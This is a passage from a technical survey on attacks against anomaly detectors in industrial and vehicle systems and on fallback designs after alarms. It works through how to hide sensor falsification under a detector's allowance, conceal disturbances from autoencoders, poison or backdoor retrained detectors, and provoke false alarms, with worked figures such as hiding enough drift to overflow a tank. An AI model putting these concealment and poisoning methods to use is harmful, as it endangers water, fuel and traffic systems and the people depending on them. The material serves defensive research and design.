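Residuals no larger than the allowance b never increase the cumulative sum S at the tank. An attacker who controls the level reading and knows b can exploit this by always reporting a level δ centimetres below the one the detector predicts, with δ no larger than b. If S starts at zero, it stays there however long the attack lasts, while the gap between the true and the reported level can grow at a rate of

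b/Δt = 0.4 centimetres per minute = 24 centimetres per hour.

The PLC receives the same false level and uses it to operate the valve. The table starts with the tank filling and a correct reading of 60 centimetres.

| Minutes | Reported level (cm) | True level (cm) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | The attack begins |
| 33 | 80 | 93 | The PLC closes the valve |
| 49 | 50 | 70 | The PLC opens it again |
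| 80 | 68 | 100 | A tank 1 metre high overflows |

The reported level never leaves its normal range, and S never rises above zero. An attacker needs the flow readings to do this exactly, because the prediction depends on them. An attacker without them has to use a smaller δ to leave room for noise.

An allowance of 0.4 centimetres is not unusually large. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) sets its allowance at 5% of the standard deviation of the data. For a level that moves steadily between 50 and 80 centimetres, that would be 0.43 centimetres.

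Taking readings more often makes the problem worse unless b shrinks too. With one reading a second and the same b, the attacker could hide 24 centimetres a minute.

A second, slower check can limit the drift. If the detector also compares the level with the flows over an hour, with a threshold of 5 centimetres, the attacker can hide at most 5 centimetres of drift an hour, or 8 if the inflow meter reads 2% too low. PASAD, which learns how a signal normally varies over time, might also detect the attack, because the reported level takes 50 minutes instead of 30 to rise from 50 to 80 centimetres.

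### Hiding an attack from an autoencoder

An autoencoder checks many readings against one another, so a small error in one reading is not enough to hide a large disturbance. Erba and colleagues compared three ways to hide such a disturbance, the simplest of which was to replay readings from the same time of day a few days earlier.

Their iterative method is for a white-box attacker. It finds the reading that the autoencoder reconstructs worst, tries other values from that reading's normal range, and keeps the one that lowers the total error most. It repeats this until the error falls below the threshold or it reaches a set number of attempts.

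The learned method needs no knowledge of the detector. The attacker records normal traffic and trains a separate autoencoder on it. During the attack, this network turns the true readings into similar ones that fit normal operation. The attacker then rounds pump states to "on" or "off" and sets the speed of any stopped pump to zero.

The table shows recall, the share of attack readings that the detector still flagged. Without concealment, recall was 60% on BATADAL and 68% on WADI.

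| Data | Readings the attacker controls | Replay | Iterative | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL | 35 | 69% | 17% | 35% |
| BATADAL | 25 | 94% | 16% | 37% |
| BATADAL | 4 | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| WADI | All 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI | 60 | 70% | 7% | 40% |
| WADI | 30 | 89% | 7% | 45% |
| WADI | 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |

A full replay works very well, but a partial one can raise more alarms than no concealment. If a tank is filling while the attacker replays levels from when it was draining, the flow meters show more water entering than leaving, yet the reported level falls. When the attacker replays k of n readings, k(n − k) pairs combine an old reading with a live one, and that number is largest when k is half of n. This is only a rough guide because many pairs are unrelated, but recall peaked when 25 of 43 readings were replayed on BATADAL and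 30 of 82 on WADI.

Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings, but their figures include exceptions. Replaying only the readings from one PLC lowered recall on BATADAL from 60% to 36%. On WADI, replaying four readings lowered recall from 68% to 44%, while replaying ten lowered it only to 65%. The other two methods reduced recall in every case, although the attacker in the table could choose the most useful readings for each attack. Limited to the readings from one PLC on WADI, the iterative method still lowered recall to 12%.

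The iterative method took 2.3 seconds per set of readings on BATADAL and 0.6 seconds on WADI, fast enough for both. The learned method took 2 to 5 milliseconds. Trained on only a twentieth of the BATADAL recordings of normal operation, it still lowered the detector's recall to 22%.

The team also tried both methods on the running WADI plant, with the attacker controlling all readings. The detector detected four of five disturbances when they were not concealed, but none when they were. However, the researchers simulated the falsification instead of changing values in the plant's network traffic. The trial therefore shows that the calculations are fast enough, but not that an intruder could insert the false readings into that traffic.

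### Rules and detectors without neural networks

Many plants also check that fixed rules hold. At SWaT, for example, the inlet valve must be open within 12 seconds of the first tank's level falling to 500 millimetres. Jia and colleagues tried to evade 23 such rules and a neural detector at the same time. The detector forecasts readings with a recurrent network and tracks the cumulative sum of the errors.

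The attacker knows the network completely but learns about the rules only whether a set of values passes them. To hide an attack, the method shifts each value x in the direction that reduces the forecast error ℓ:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ℓ).

For sensors, ε was 1% or 10% of the normalised range. Valves and pumps can't move by 10%, so the method switched them to another state. It also shifted normal readings the opposite way to cause false alarms.

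With 10% changes, the detector's accuracy on SWaT fell from 89% to 29%, but the rules caught 88% of the altered inputs. Most of those broke the same rule about two pumps. The team then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate solutions, to find pump and valve states that satisfied the rules. With those states, the altered data passed the rule checks, and the detector's accuracy was 40%.

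That result is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems, because accuracy also counts false alarms. The detector still flagged 76% of attack readings, down from 86%, but only 14% of its alarms were correct. The method mainly caused a large number of false alarms. These could lead operators to ignore a real one, but they also show that something is wrong. Changing only the sensor readings, by 1%, hid more attack readings, reducing the share flagged to 53%. Jia and colleagues did not test whether their attacks could damage the plant.

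Detectors without neural networks can also be evaded. Some, such as rule-based detectors, provide no gradient to show an attacker which small change would help. *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2023) presents a general method that doesn't need a gradient. It completely evaded a wide range of detectors and altered fewer samples than earlier black-box attacks, but it requires full knowledge of the detector.

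### Concealment under realistic conditions

Researchers usually test evasion attacks by altering recorded plant data and running the detector on the result. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (2024), Erba, Murillo and colleagues object that this assumes the attacker has instant access to data from the whole plant and unlimited computing power.

Some published methods would require the attacker to know future readings. Suppose a detector predicts the tank's level at 10:10 from the readings since 10:00. To make the 10:10 value look normal by altering those earlier readings, an attacker must either know at 10:00 how the disturbed tank will behave or later change values that the historian has already stored. Other methods need recordings of the attack's effects, which an attacker could hardly collect without setting off the alarm.

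These objections apply to five of the nine methods in the review, including the one by Jia and colleagues. Three of the four methods that passed come from earlier papers by the review's lead author, which is a reason for some caution, but the objections are sound.

For a practical test, the team connected a simulation of the BATADAL water network to an emulated industrial network. The attacker intercepted messages between the PLCs and the supervisory system, where an autoencoder was the detector. The attacker could replay individual values, replay whole network packets, or use the learned method from 2020. The table shows recall for five of the disturbances.

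| Disturbance | No concealment | Values replayed | Packets replayed | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 7 drained by switching off pumps | 86% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Tank 7 drained by reporting a false level | 100% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Tank 4 overfilled by reporting a false level | 100% | 92% | 91% | Not tested |
| Tank 1 overfilled for 94 hours | 35% | 47% | 26% | Not tested |
| Tank 2 overfilled for 100 hours | 25% | 32% | 5% | 11% |

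Replaying a few values achieved little and sometimes raised the detector's recall. The learned method helped the attacker in every case where the team tried it, but far less than in 2020. None of the methods hid a disturbance that the detector recognised well. Tank 7's drainage lasted 31 hours, and the detector still flagged 80% of the readings from that period, so an operator would have had ample warning.

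The lowest recall, 5%, was partly an accident. Replaying several packets at once caused an error in the network software, so some readings froze while others replayed as planned. This mixture looked more normal to the detector than a correct replay did. An attacker couldn't rely on this error, because equipment in a real plant might respond differently.

The 2024 results may understate what a capable attacker can do, because the team didn't test the white-box methods, which it considers practical. They may also overstate it, because the simulation waited for the attacker to receive and alter every value, and a real plant would not wait. The detector was more sensitive than in 2020, with a false positive rate of 3% to 9% instead of 1%, so the two studies are not directly comparable. The attacker could still conceal disturbances, but mostly those that the detector already struggled to recognise.

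### Poisoning a detector that learns from new data

A more patient attacker can exploit a detector's regular retraining to change which readings it classifies as normal. Kravchik and colleagues studied an attacker who controls some sensors, knows the detector, and feeds it false readings before each retraining. The plant retrains the detector only on readings that raised no alarm, so each false reading has to pass the current detector.

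Let X be the attack that the attacker wants to hide later, D the genuine training data and P the added false readings. The attacker looks for the P that minimises

L(X, w(P)),

where w(P) denotes the detector's parameters after training on D and P together, and L is its reconstruction error. Both P and genuine readings must stay below the alarm threshold, since a detector that suddenly raised false alarms would attract attention.

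Suppose a simple detector learns the lowest normal level in the tank, 50 centimetres, and tolerates readings up to 2 centimetres below it. The attacker wants it to accept a false reading of 40, which would keep the inlet valve open while the tank overflows. A reading of 48 passes now, and once the detector has retrained on that reading, 46 passes too. After four such retrainings, the detector accepts 40.

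Kravchik and colleagues developed two algorithms for corrupting neural detectors. One interpolates between normal readings and the planned attack, while the other works backwards through the training process to calculate how each false reading would change the detector. Both were effective on synthetic data and on recordings from a test bed.

Poisoning the detector was harder in a simulated chemical plant because the plant's controllers responded to the false readings. If an attacker reports the tank's level as too low, the PLC lets in more water, which changes other readings and may expose the attacker. Poisoning an existing recording avoids this problem, so tests that use only recordings make the attack look easier than it is.

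### Backdoors

Poisoning of this kind requires the attacker to know in advance what the attack will look like. An attacker can avoid this requirement with a backdoor, which involves training the detector to accept almost any readings that arrive with a particular signal, called a trigger. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) used combinations of pump and valve states as triggers in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*.

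BATADAL has 12 such states, each on or off, which gives 4,096 combinations, but only 88 occur in the normal training data. The attacker, perhaps an insider or the company that trains the detector, chooses one of the other combinations as a trigger and writes it into 2% to 20% of the training records, then reports the same combination during the later attack. The most successful version used the concealment methods from 2020 to choose the trigger.

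The clean detector had a recall of 0.999 on a set of attack readings that the team compiled. With the most effective kind of backdoor, recall averaged 0.522 over ten training runs. In another test, average recall over 14 BATADAL attacks fell from 0.58 to 0.19, and the detector missed two of the attacks completely. The 0.19 figure uses the best result for each attack, but a real attacker would have only one try.

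The backdoor also makes the detector less accurate when the trigger is absent. On the original test data, accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%, but recall fell from 60% to 47%. Walita and colleagues consider this minor. A buyer with a clean detector for comparison might notice it, but most buyers won't have one.

The attacker must also falsify the reports of all 12 states during the attack. When the attacker controlled only one PLC, average recall fell just to 0.52. Since the trigger is a combination that never occurs in normal operation, checking against a list of the 88 known combinations would expose it. The operator would have to compile that list from records the attacker hasn't altered, and the check would also flag genuine combinations that are new.

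Walita and colleagues argue that ordinary poisoning doesn't reliably hide attacks it wasn't designed for. They tested seven detectors, each poisoned to hide a different SWaT attack, on the other six attacks. In 26 of the 42 cases, the detector missed the attack. Poisoning may therefore be more flexible than they suggest, though an attacker can't rely on it.

### Attack readings in the training data

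Training data can become contaminated without a sophisticated algorithm, for instance when someone forgets to label a past attack in the historian. Ozbek and colleagues tested how contamination affects 11 detectors on SWaT. They either added attack readings to the normal training data, chosen at random or for being closest to the normal average, or added random noise to some of the normal readings. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the normal data. The table gives F1 scores for eight of the detectors.

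| Detector | F1 with clean data | Largest drop in any test |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Random attack readings did the most damage. When they made up 1% of the training data, the F1 of the local outlier factor fell from 0.88 to 0.40 and that of the LSTM autoencoder from 0.88 to 0.44. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training example, so as few as five similar attack readings in the training data can make a later one look normal. By contrast, PCA summarises the whole data set in a few broad patterns, and 1% of the data barely shifts them.

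Noise had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one small noise level. The damage from attack readings may be overstated, because for most detectors the random split of the recordings could put readings from the same attack into both the training and the test data. The results therefore apply best to a repeat of an attack that someone mislabelled. However, the test was lenient on the detectors, because the team set every threshold with clean, correctly labelled data.

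An operator who can't be sure old records are clean has good reason to choose PCA. Its F1 score is 0.07 lower than the best detector's on clean data, but it drops very little when the data is contaminated.

### Training on attack samples

A designer can also label attack samples as attacks and train a classifier to recognise them. Erba and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that an autoencoder detector can't be trained this way, because it learns only from normal data and has no category for attacks. The classifier therefore has to be a second model.

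Jia and colleagues trained two such models, a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Half of the examples were original data and half were altered by their own method. Both models recognised at least 99% of test examples correctly when the alterations matched those used in training in type and size.

Detectors varied widely in how well they caught types of alteration they had not been trained on. On SWaT, a network trained on 10% sensor changes did no better than guessing on 1% changes, while a random forest trained on the 1% changes was 99% accurate on all four types. On WADI, random forests did well whichever type they were trained on. Training on the smallest alterations therefore seems better, but the evidence is limited to one method on two test beds.

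All the altered samples came from the same method, and no attacker in these tests tried to evade the second model. When Carlini and Wagner tried to evade networks trained to recognise altered images, the networks caught none of their attacks. A second model may still stop an intruder who reuses a published method, provided that its training samples never get into the detector's normal data.

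## What the system does after an alarm

After a detector raises an alarm, a program or a person must still act on it. If a detector flags the false level reading at the tank, for example, the inlet valve stays open until one of them closes it. Designers therefore plan fallbacks, and the table lists the main options from mildest to most severe.

| Response | In a car | At the water tank | What it relies on |
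|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore one sensor | Drive on without one camera | Use the other level sensors | Sensors that measure the same thing |
| Replace its readings | Estimate the position from speed and steering | Calculate the level from the flows | A model and the remaining sensors |
| Restrict operation | Drive more slowly | Fill the tank only to 0.6 metres | Enough sound data for an easier task |
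| Hand over to a human | Alert the driver or a remote worker | Have an operator work the valve | Someone who is ready and has true information |
| Stop | Brake to a halt | Close the valve and stop the pumps | A safe place or state to stop in |

Ignoring a sensor is easy if there are spares. If three level sensors report 0.60, 0.90 and 0.91 metres, a controller that always uses the middle value works with 0.90. An attacker who controls one sensor can't push that value outside the range of the other two, but controlling two sensors removes that limit. Cars often have no spare for a particular task. For example, only cameras can read a speed-limit sign.

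Restricting a system's operation makes its task easier. Suppose a car loses its long-range lidar and can now reliably find obstacles only within 40 metres. If it needs 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s², it can stop within that distance from speeds up to 58 km/h.

A human can take over only after working out what is happening. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues point out in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (2024) that the driver has no active driving tasks at level 3 or above on the industry's automation scale. A driver who has been reading may need several seconds to understand the situation. If the car allows ten seconds, it travels 278 metres at 100 km/h before the driver acts and has to steer itself over that distance with sensors that have just set off an alarm.

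Stopping is the simplest response to program. *CyFence* (2025), a design for protecting controllers from tampering, recommends it for systems such as anti-lock brakes, where the right response is always to stop the car. For machines such as robots that work alongside people, the best response depends on the situation, but a shutdown is still workable, according to the paper.

### Replacing a sensor's readings

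Much of the research on replacing false readings concerns drones, because a drone can't simply stop in mid-air. Many drones land automatically when something fails, but a drone under attack may come down somewhere dangerous or where the attacker can take it.

One approach is to disconnect every sensor after an alarm and steer by a model of the vehicle, starting from its last trusted position and speed. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes two attacks on a drone in which this approach failed. In the first, the researchers falsified the satellite positioning and accelerometer data while the drone was climbing to 10 metres. The recovery software disconnected all five types of sensor, including the three that still worked. Without any measurement of its height, the drone shot up to 18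 metres. In the second, the attack came during landing, and the drone touched down 15 metres from its destination.

Their own system, DeLorean, disconnects only the sensors under attack. During normal flight it records the vehicle's state, meaning its position, speed, orientation and so on, in successive time windows. When the detector raises an alarm, DeLorean discards the current window, which may already contain false data, and goes back to the one before. It then looks for the falsified sensors. For each quantity i, it measures how much the value changes from one moment to the next,

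eᵢ(t) = |xᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t−1)|,

and compares the change with a limit based on flights without attacks. If two successive measurements exceed the limit, DeLorean treats the sensor behind that quantity as compromised. Requiring two keeps a brief gust of wind from disconnecting a good sensor. Finally, it calculates the missing values by running the model forward from the last trusted state,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),

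where u is the command sent to the motors. The other sensors continue to supply live data.

DeLorean identified attacked sensors 96% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%, and the vehicles recovered in 93% of cases. The diagnosis also double-checks the alarm, which cut needless recoveries to about a quarter of the number under three other diagnosis methods.

These results don't transfer easily to cars. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination, which is about the width of three traffic lanes. The tests also assumed a path free of obstacles.

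A recovery method can prevent a crash and still take the vehicle somewhere dangerous. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes a drone that had orders to stay above 25 metres. When the researchers attacked its gyroscope, an earlier recovery method prevented a crash but then flew the drone at 15 metres, where it could have hit a building. SpecGuard instead trains a neural network in simulation and rewards it for staying within such limits during an attack. In tests that attacked one sensor at a time, the vehicles recovered in 92% of cases and kept to all their limits in 87.5%. This fallback is also a learned model, so a designer who adds it because learned models can fail has to explain why it won't fail too.

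Plants can also replace a compromised sensor's readings. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Securing Water Distribution Systems* (2020) proposes a "virtual sensor", a neural network that takes physical equations into account and estimates what the sensor should be reporting. This is meant to give operators time to deal with the attack without shutting the system down.

The faster the estimate drifts, the less time operators have to respond. If the tank's inflow meter reads 2% too low, a level calculated from the flows alone falls 3 centimetres behind the true level for every hour of filling. The inlet valve is open about 60% of the time, so the error grows by an average of 1.8 centimetres an hour. The valve should close at 80 centimetres and the tank is 1 metre high, which leaves a margin of 20 centimetres, or about 11 hours before the tank overflows. That is long enough to send someone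 to check the tank, provided the attacker hasn't falsified the flow readings as well.

### The Simplex architecture

A designer may want to use a learned controller that drives well but is too complex to verify. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed, pairs this controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the system, but a decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the state becomes unsafe.

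Sha (2008) explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. There may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so Simplex checks only whether the system would still be in a safe region after carrying it out.

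The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. Sha says the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. In some fighter aircraft, the trusted controller is only a fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents collisions with the ground by rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

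The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while the system is still in a state from which that controller can keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states recoverable. Because the system's state can change between checks, the module switches slightly before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller could just brake. A car at speed v that brakes at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. With the obstacle d metres ahead, its spare distance is

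m = d − v²/(2b).

The state is recoverable as long as m is not negative. If the complex controller accelerates at rate a, the spare distance shrinks by v(1 + a/b) metres a second, partly because the car is getting closer and partly because a faster car needs longer to stop. A decision module that checks every Δt seconds should therefore switch when

m < v(1 + a/b)Δt.

Suppose the car travels at 100 km/h, can brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and checks ten times a second. Braking takes 96 metres and the extra margin is about 4, so the simple controller takes over about 101 metres from the obstacle, regardless of what the learned controller was about to do.

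A cautious estimate of the recoverable region is safe but makes the simple controller take over too often. If the designer assumes an icy road all year, the car will brake for distant obstacles on dry summer days. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this for mobile robots with a system that calculates the region during operation from current conditions and chooses among several trusted controllers. The system gave the learned controller more freedom and stayed safe when they introduced faults.

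### When both controllers read the same false data

Simplex protects against a bad controller but not necessarily against bad sensor data. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the standard design, in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. The decision module usually relies on that data too.

Suppose an attacker makes the obstacle in the braking example appear 20 metres farther away than it is. The decision module switches to the simple controller when the reported distance is 101 metres, but the true distance is then only 81. The controller brakes as designed, and the car hits the obstacle at about 40 km/h. The proof that the controller is safe is valid, but it assumes that the reported distance is correct.

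*Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of nearly two decades of research, concludes that the Simplex fallback design does not address sensor spoofing or timing faults. Demonstrations often assume that there is no attacker. For example, *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) shows a simulated car falling back safely, but only when its main controller fails at random. Other fallback designs assume that the backup controller is immune to attack, an assumption that *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) criticises.

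Two other designs in Bulusu's review have a similar gap. One sends each input to the backup controller after a short delay, so the backup can discard a malicious input that crashes the main controller. The other restarts the controllers in turn, as often as every 100 milliseconds, to wipe out malware. Neither design stops a false but plausible distance reading, because it doesn't crash the controller and would still reach it after a restart.

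Tsai and colleagues tested a fallback for the perception software of a small-scale car. The car regularly computes a digital fingerprint of its perception network's files. If the fingerprint changes, the car restores the trusted files and uses a backup perception module without stopping. In one test, the car detected the tampering within 0.03 seconds and restored the files in another 0.002 seconds. In a separate run, it still stopped at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack.

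The checks ran every one, three or five seconds, so a change made just after a check could presumably go unnoticed for most of that interval. The method also detects only altered software. A sticker on a stop sign leaves every file intact, so the fingerprint stays the same.

The better remedy is to give the fallback its own source of data. A radar used only for emergency braking would still measure the true distance if the attacker had fooled the cameras. Castelino and colleagues propose comparing a car's list of detected objects with those of nearby cars and roadside sensors, and handing control to a fallback if the car has missed something. An attacker would then have to fool several vehicles at once. They presented this as a concept, without test results, and the messages from other vehicles would need protection from falsification.

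A designer can also allow for false data by enlarging the safety margin. Adding 20 metres to the switching distance would have prevented the collision above. But it would also make the car brake earlier for every real obstacle, and it wouldn't help against an error of 40 metres.

### Bringing a car to a safe stop

When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. It may stop in its own lane, on the hard shoulder or in a parking space.

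A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. The table shows the time and distance it needs to stop in its lane. The figures assume that the detector takes half a second to raise an alarm and that the car then brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of emergency braking.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| Braking to a halt | 6.9 s | 96 m |
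| Total | 7.4 s | 110 m |

At 100 km/h, each further second before the car starts braking adds 28 metres to the stopping distance. Braking at 8 m/s² would cut the braking distance to 48 metres, but a driver close behind might not stop in time. From 50 km/h, the total stopping distance is only 31 metres.

The car also has to steer during those 7.4 seconds. If it has lost its cameras, it may have to follow the lane using its last good image of the road and its measured speed and steering. On a straight road, a heading error of half a degree moves the car almost 1 metre sideways over 110 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it would end up partly in the next lane.

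Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer for the passengers than stopping in traffic, but getting there requires a lane change and thus a reliable view of the cars alongside. A vehicle with badly impaired sensors may have to stop in traffic because it can't change lanes safely.

### When stopping does harm

Two incidents in San Francisco show how fallbacks can go wrong on public roads. Neither involved an attack.

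On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is often sensible. The choice of manoeuvre therefore depended on the software classifying the collision correctly. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

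A car that has stopped sometimes needs to move again, for example if it is on a railway crossing. But once stopped, it has time to check for people around and underneath it, or to ask a human, before it moves.

The second incident, on 20 December 2025, involved many cars at once. A fire at an electricity substation contributed to an outage that affected about 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed. The outage caused a surge in these requests, the answers came late, and cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

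Asking a human operator for help is a reasonable fallback when one car raises an alarm, but it works badly when the same event triggers alarms in hundreds of cars. If 300 cars send requests at the same moment and 20 operators take 30 seconds to handle each one, the last cars wait seven and a half minutes for an answer, possibly while blocking a fire engine. Designers who test the fallback on one car at a time will miss this problem.

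### Alarms provoked on purpose

An attacker who can't make a car crash may still be able to make it stop by setting off the detector's alarm. This is usually easier than evading the detector, because the attacker only needs to push the score above the threshold, and a crude disturbance such as a bright lamp may be enough. A lower threshold makes the alarm even easier to set off.

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. This was hardly an adversarial input in the usual sense, because the cars correctly registered an object on the bonnet. But the protesters exploited the cars' cautious response without any knowledge of their software.

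The same trick could be more dangerous on a motorway, and a thief could use it to stop a delivery vehicle in a chosen place. In a plant, an attacker could push a falsified reading past a shutdown limit and halt production without damaging anything, or provoke false alarms until operators switch the detector off.

A system can reduce the damage by responding mildly to a first, uncertain alarm, such as by slowing down, and stopping fully only if other evidence supports the alarm. Similarly, in DeLorean, a false alarm leads to a recovery only if a separate diagnosis also finds a compromised sensor. A car can also stay at the lower speed for a minimum time after an alarm ends, so that an attacker can't make it brake and accelerate repeatedly by switching a lamp on and off.

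A mild first response has a cost, though. If the alarm is genuine, the car loses stopping distance while it looks for confirmation.

### Safety instrumented systems

Process plants have long separated protection from normal control. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, controller and valves or switches, which are used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. At the tank, a separate float switch at 0.95 metres could close a second inlet valve. The switch would still work if an attacker froze the PLC's level reading at 0.60 metres. This avoids the main weakness of Simplex, because the trusted controller doesn't share its data with the controller it protects against.

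Designers often use three sensors and shut the process down if at least two of them exceed the limit. If each sensor independently fails to respond with probability p, the shutdown fails with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If the plant shuts down when two of its three sensors report a dangerous value, and each sensor independently has a 1% chance of failing to report one, the chance that the shutdown fails is 0.03%. The chance of a needless shutdown is calculated the same way, using the chance that a sensor wrongly reports a dangerous value. If an attacker holds one sensor at a normal value, both of the others have to work, and the risk of failure rises to about 2%. An attacker who makes one sensor report a dangerous value can't stop the plant without a second false reading.

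The safe state depends on the process. Many valves have a spring that moves them to a chosen position when they lose power, so they reach that position even if a cable is cut. A valve on a burner's fuel line normally closes. A cooling-water valve may have to open instead, because some chemical reactions keep producing heat after operators stop feeding them.

Closing the tank's inlet prevents an overflow, but the town continues to draw water. A tank filled to 0.8 metres holds 1.6 cubic metres, which lasts 53 minutes at an outflow of 1.8 cubic metres an hour. If the inlet stays closed longer than that, customers lose their water supply.

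#### Triton

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, could change the programs on Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. The intruders reached the controllers through a workstation that engineers used to program the safety system. A physical key on the controllers should have blocked changes, but someone had left it in the position that allows them.

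In August, a check between redundant processors in the controllers failed, and the safety system shut down part of the plant. Investigators then found the malware. The intruders probably didn't want the shutdown, since it exposed their attack. The US government later linked the malware to a Russian state research institute.

With control of the safety system, the intruders could have shut the plant down at any time. They could also have disabled the safety system and then used the ordinary control system to drive the process into a dangerous state. The second possibility is worse because a disabled safety system looks the same as one that has had no reason to act.

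Separate sensors don't help much if an intruder can rewrite the program that reads them. The 2026 campaign against American PLCs exploited a simpler weakness, which was that the shutdown and alarm functions ran on the same PLCs the intruders had entered. A float switch wired directly to a valve has no program to rewrite. It can apply only one fixed rule, but that is enough to prevent an overflow.

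### Running a plant by hand

When operators can't trust the control system but have to keep the process going, they can run it manually. Staff read gauges on the equipment, open and close valves themselves, and stay in touch by radio or telephone. They need to read the gauges directly because an operator who works a valve by hand but takes the level from a falsified screen will act on the same false reading as the PLC.

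The town of Braham managed the switch within a couple of hours in July 2026, but it is small and had a backup tank. That year, the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, asked 696 industrial practitioners whether their critical operations could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

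The 40% may be the more worrying figure, since it suggests that many plants have never tried. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports other survey results that support this. Only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to do the work, are required to take part in only 58% of incident drills.

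In a 2023 SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode. The later figure of 15% doesn't show a decline, because being able to run by hand for over two days is a much stricter test than having practised a plan.

Two days may also be too short. In the 2026 survey, 31% of ransomware incidents kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. Few plants have enough trained people to work valves around the clock for that long. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

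Security executives were far more optimistic than the practitioners. SANS asked them separately what would happen if attackers fully compromised their office computer systems. All of them expected production to continue, including 62% who expected it to run temporarily on manual controls. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differed and SANS didn't publish how many executives answered. Companies that sell industrial security tools sponsored the survey. Only 14% of the executives reported routine technical tests, so they had little evidence for their confidence.

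### Why the two sectors need different fallbacks

Whether to stop after an alarm depends on how likely the attack is and on the harm from either choice. If p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, H the harm from continuing during an attack and S the harm from stopping, then stopping is better when

pH > S, or p > S/H.

For a car in a quiet street, S is small and H may be a death. If H is a thousand times S, the car should stop even when the alarm has only a 0.2% chance of being genuine. For a city's water utility, S includes hospitals without water and fires that crews can't put out. If H is only twice S, operators should keep the water flowing unless the alarm has more than a 50% chance of being genuine. These ratios are invented, but they show why an alarm that justifies stopping a car may not justify shutting down a waterworks.

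The Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, shows how large S can be. After a ransomware attack on its office computers in 2021, the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. It stayed closed for six days, which led to fuel shortages and a state of emergency affecting 17 states, according to TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege*. John Strand, who owns a security company, warns in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that even taking an old system offline to secure it could disrupt power, water or healthcare.

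The division has exceptions. A factory that makes paint in batches can often stop between batches at little cost. Stopping a car in a tunnel, or a whole fleet at rush hour, causes harm.

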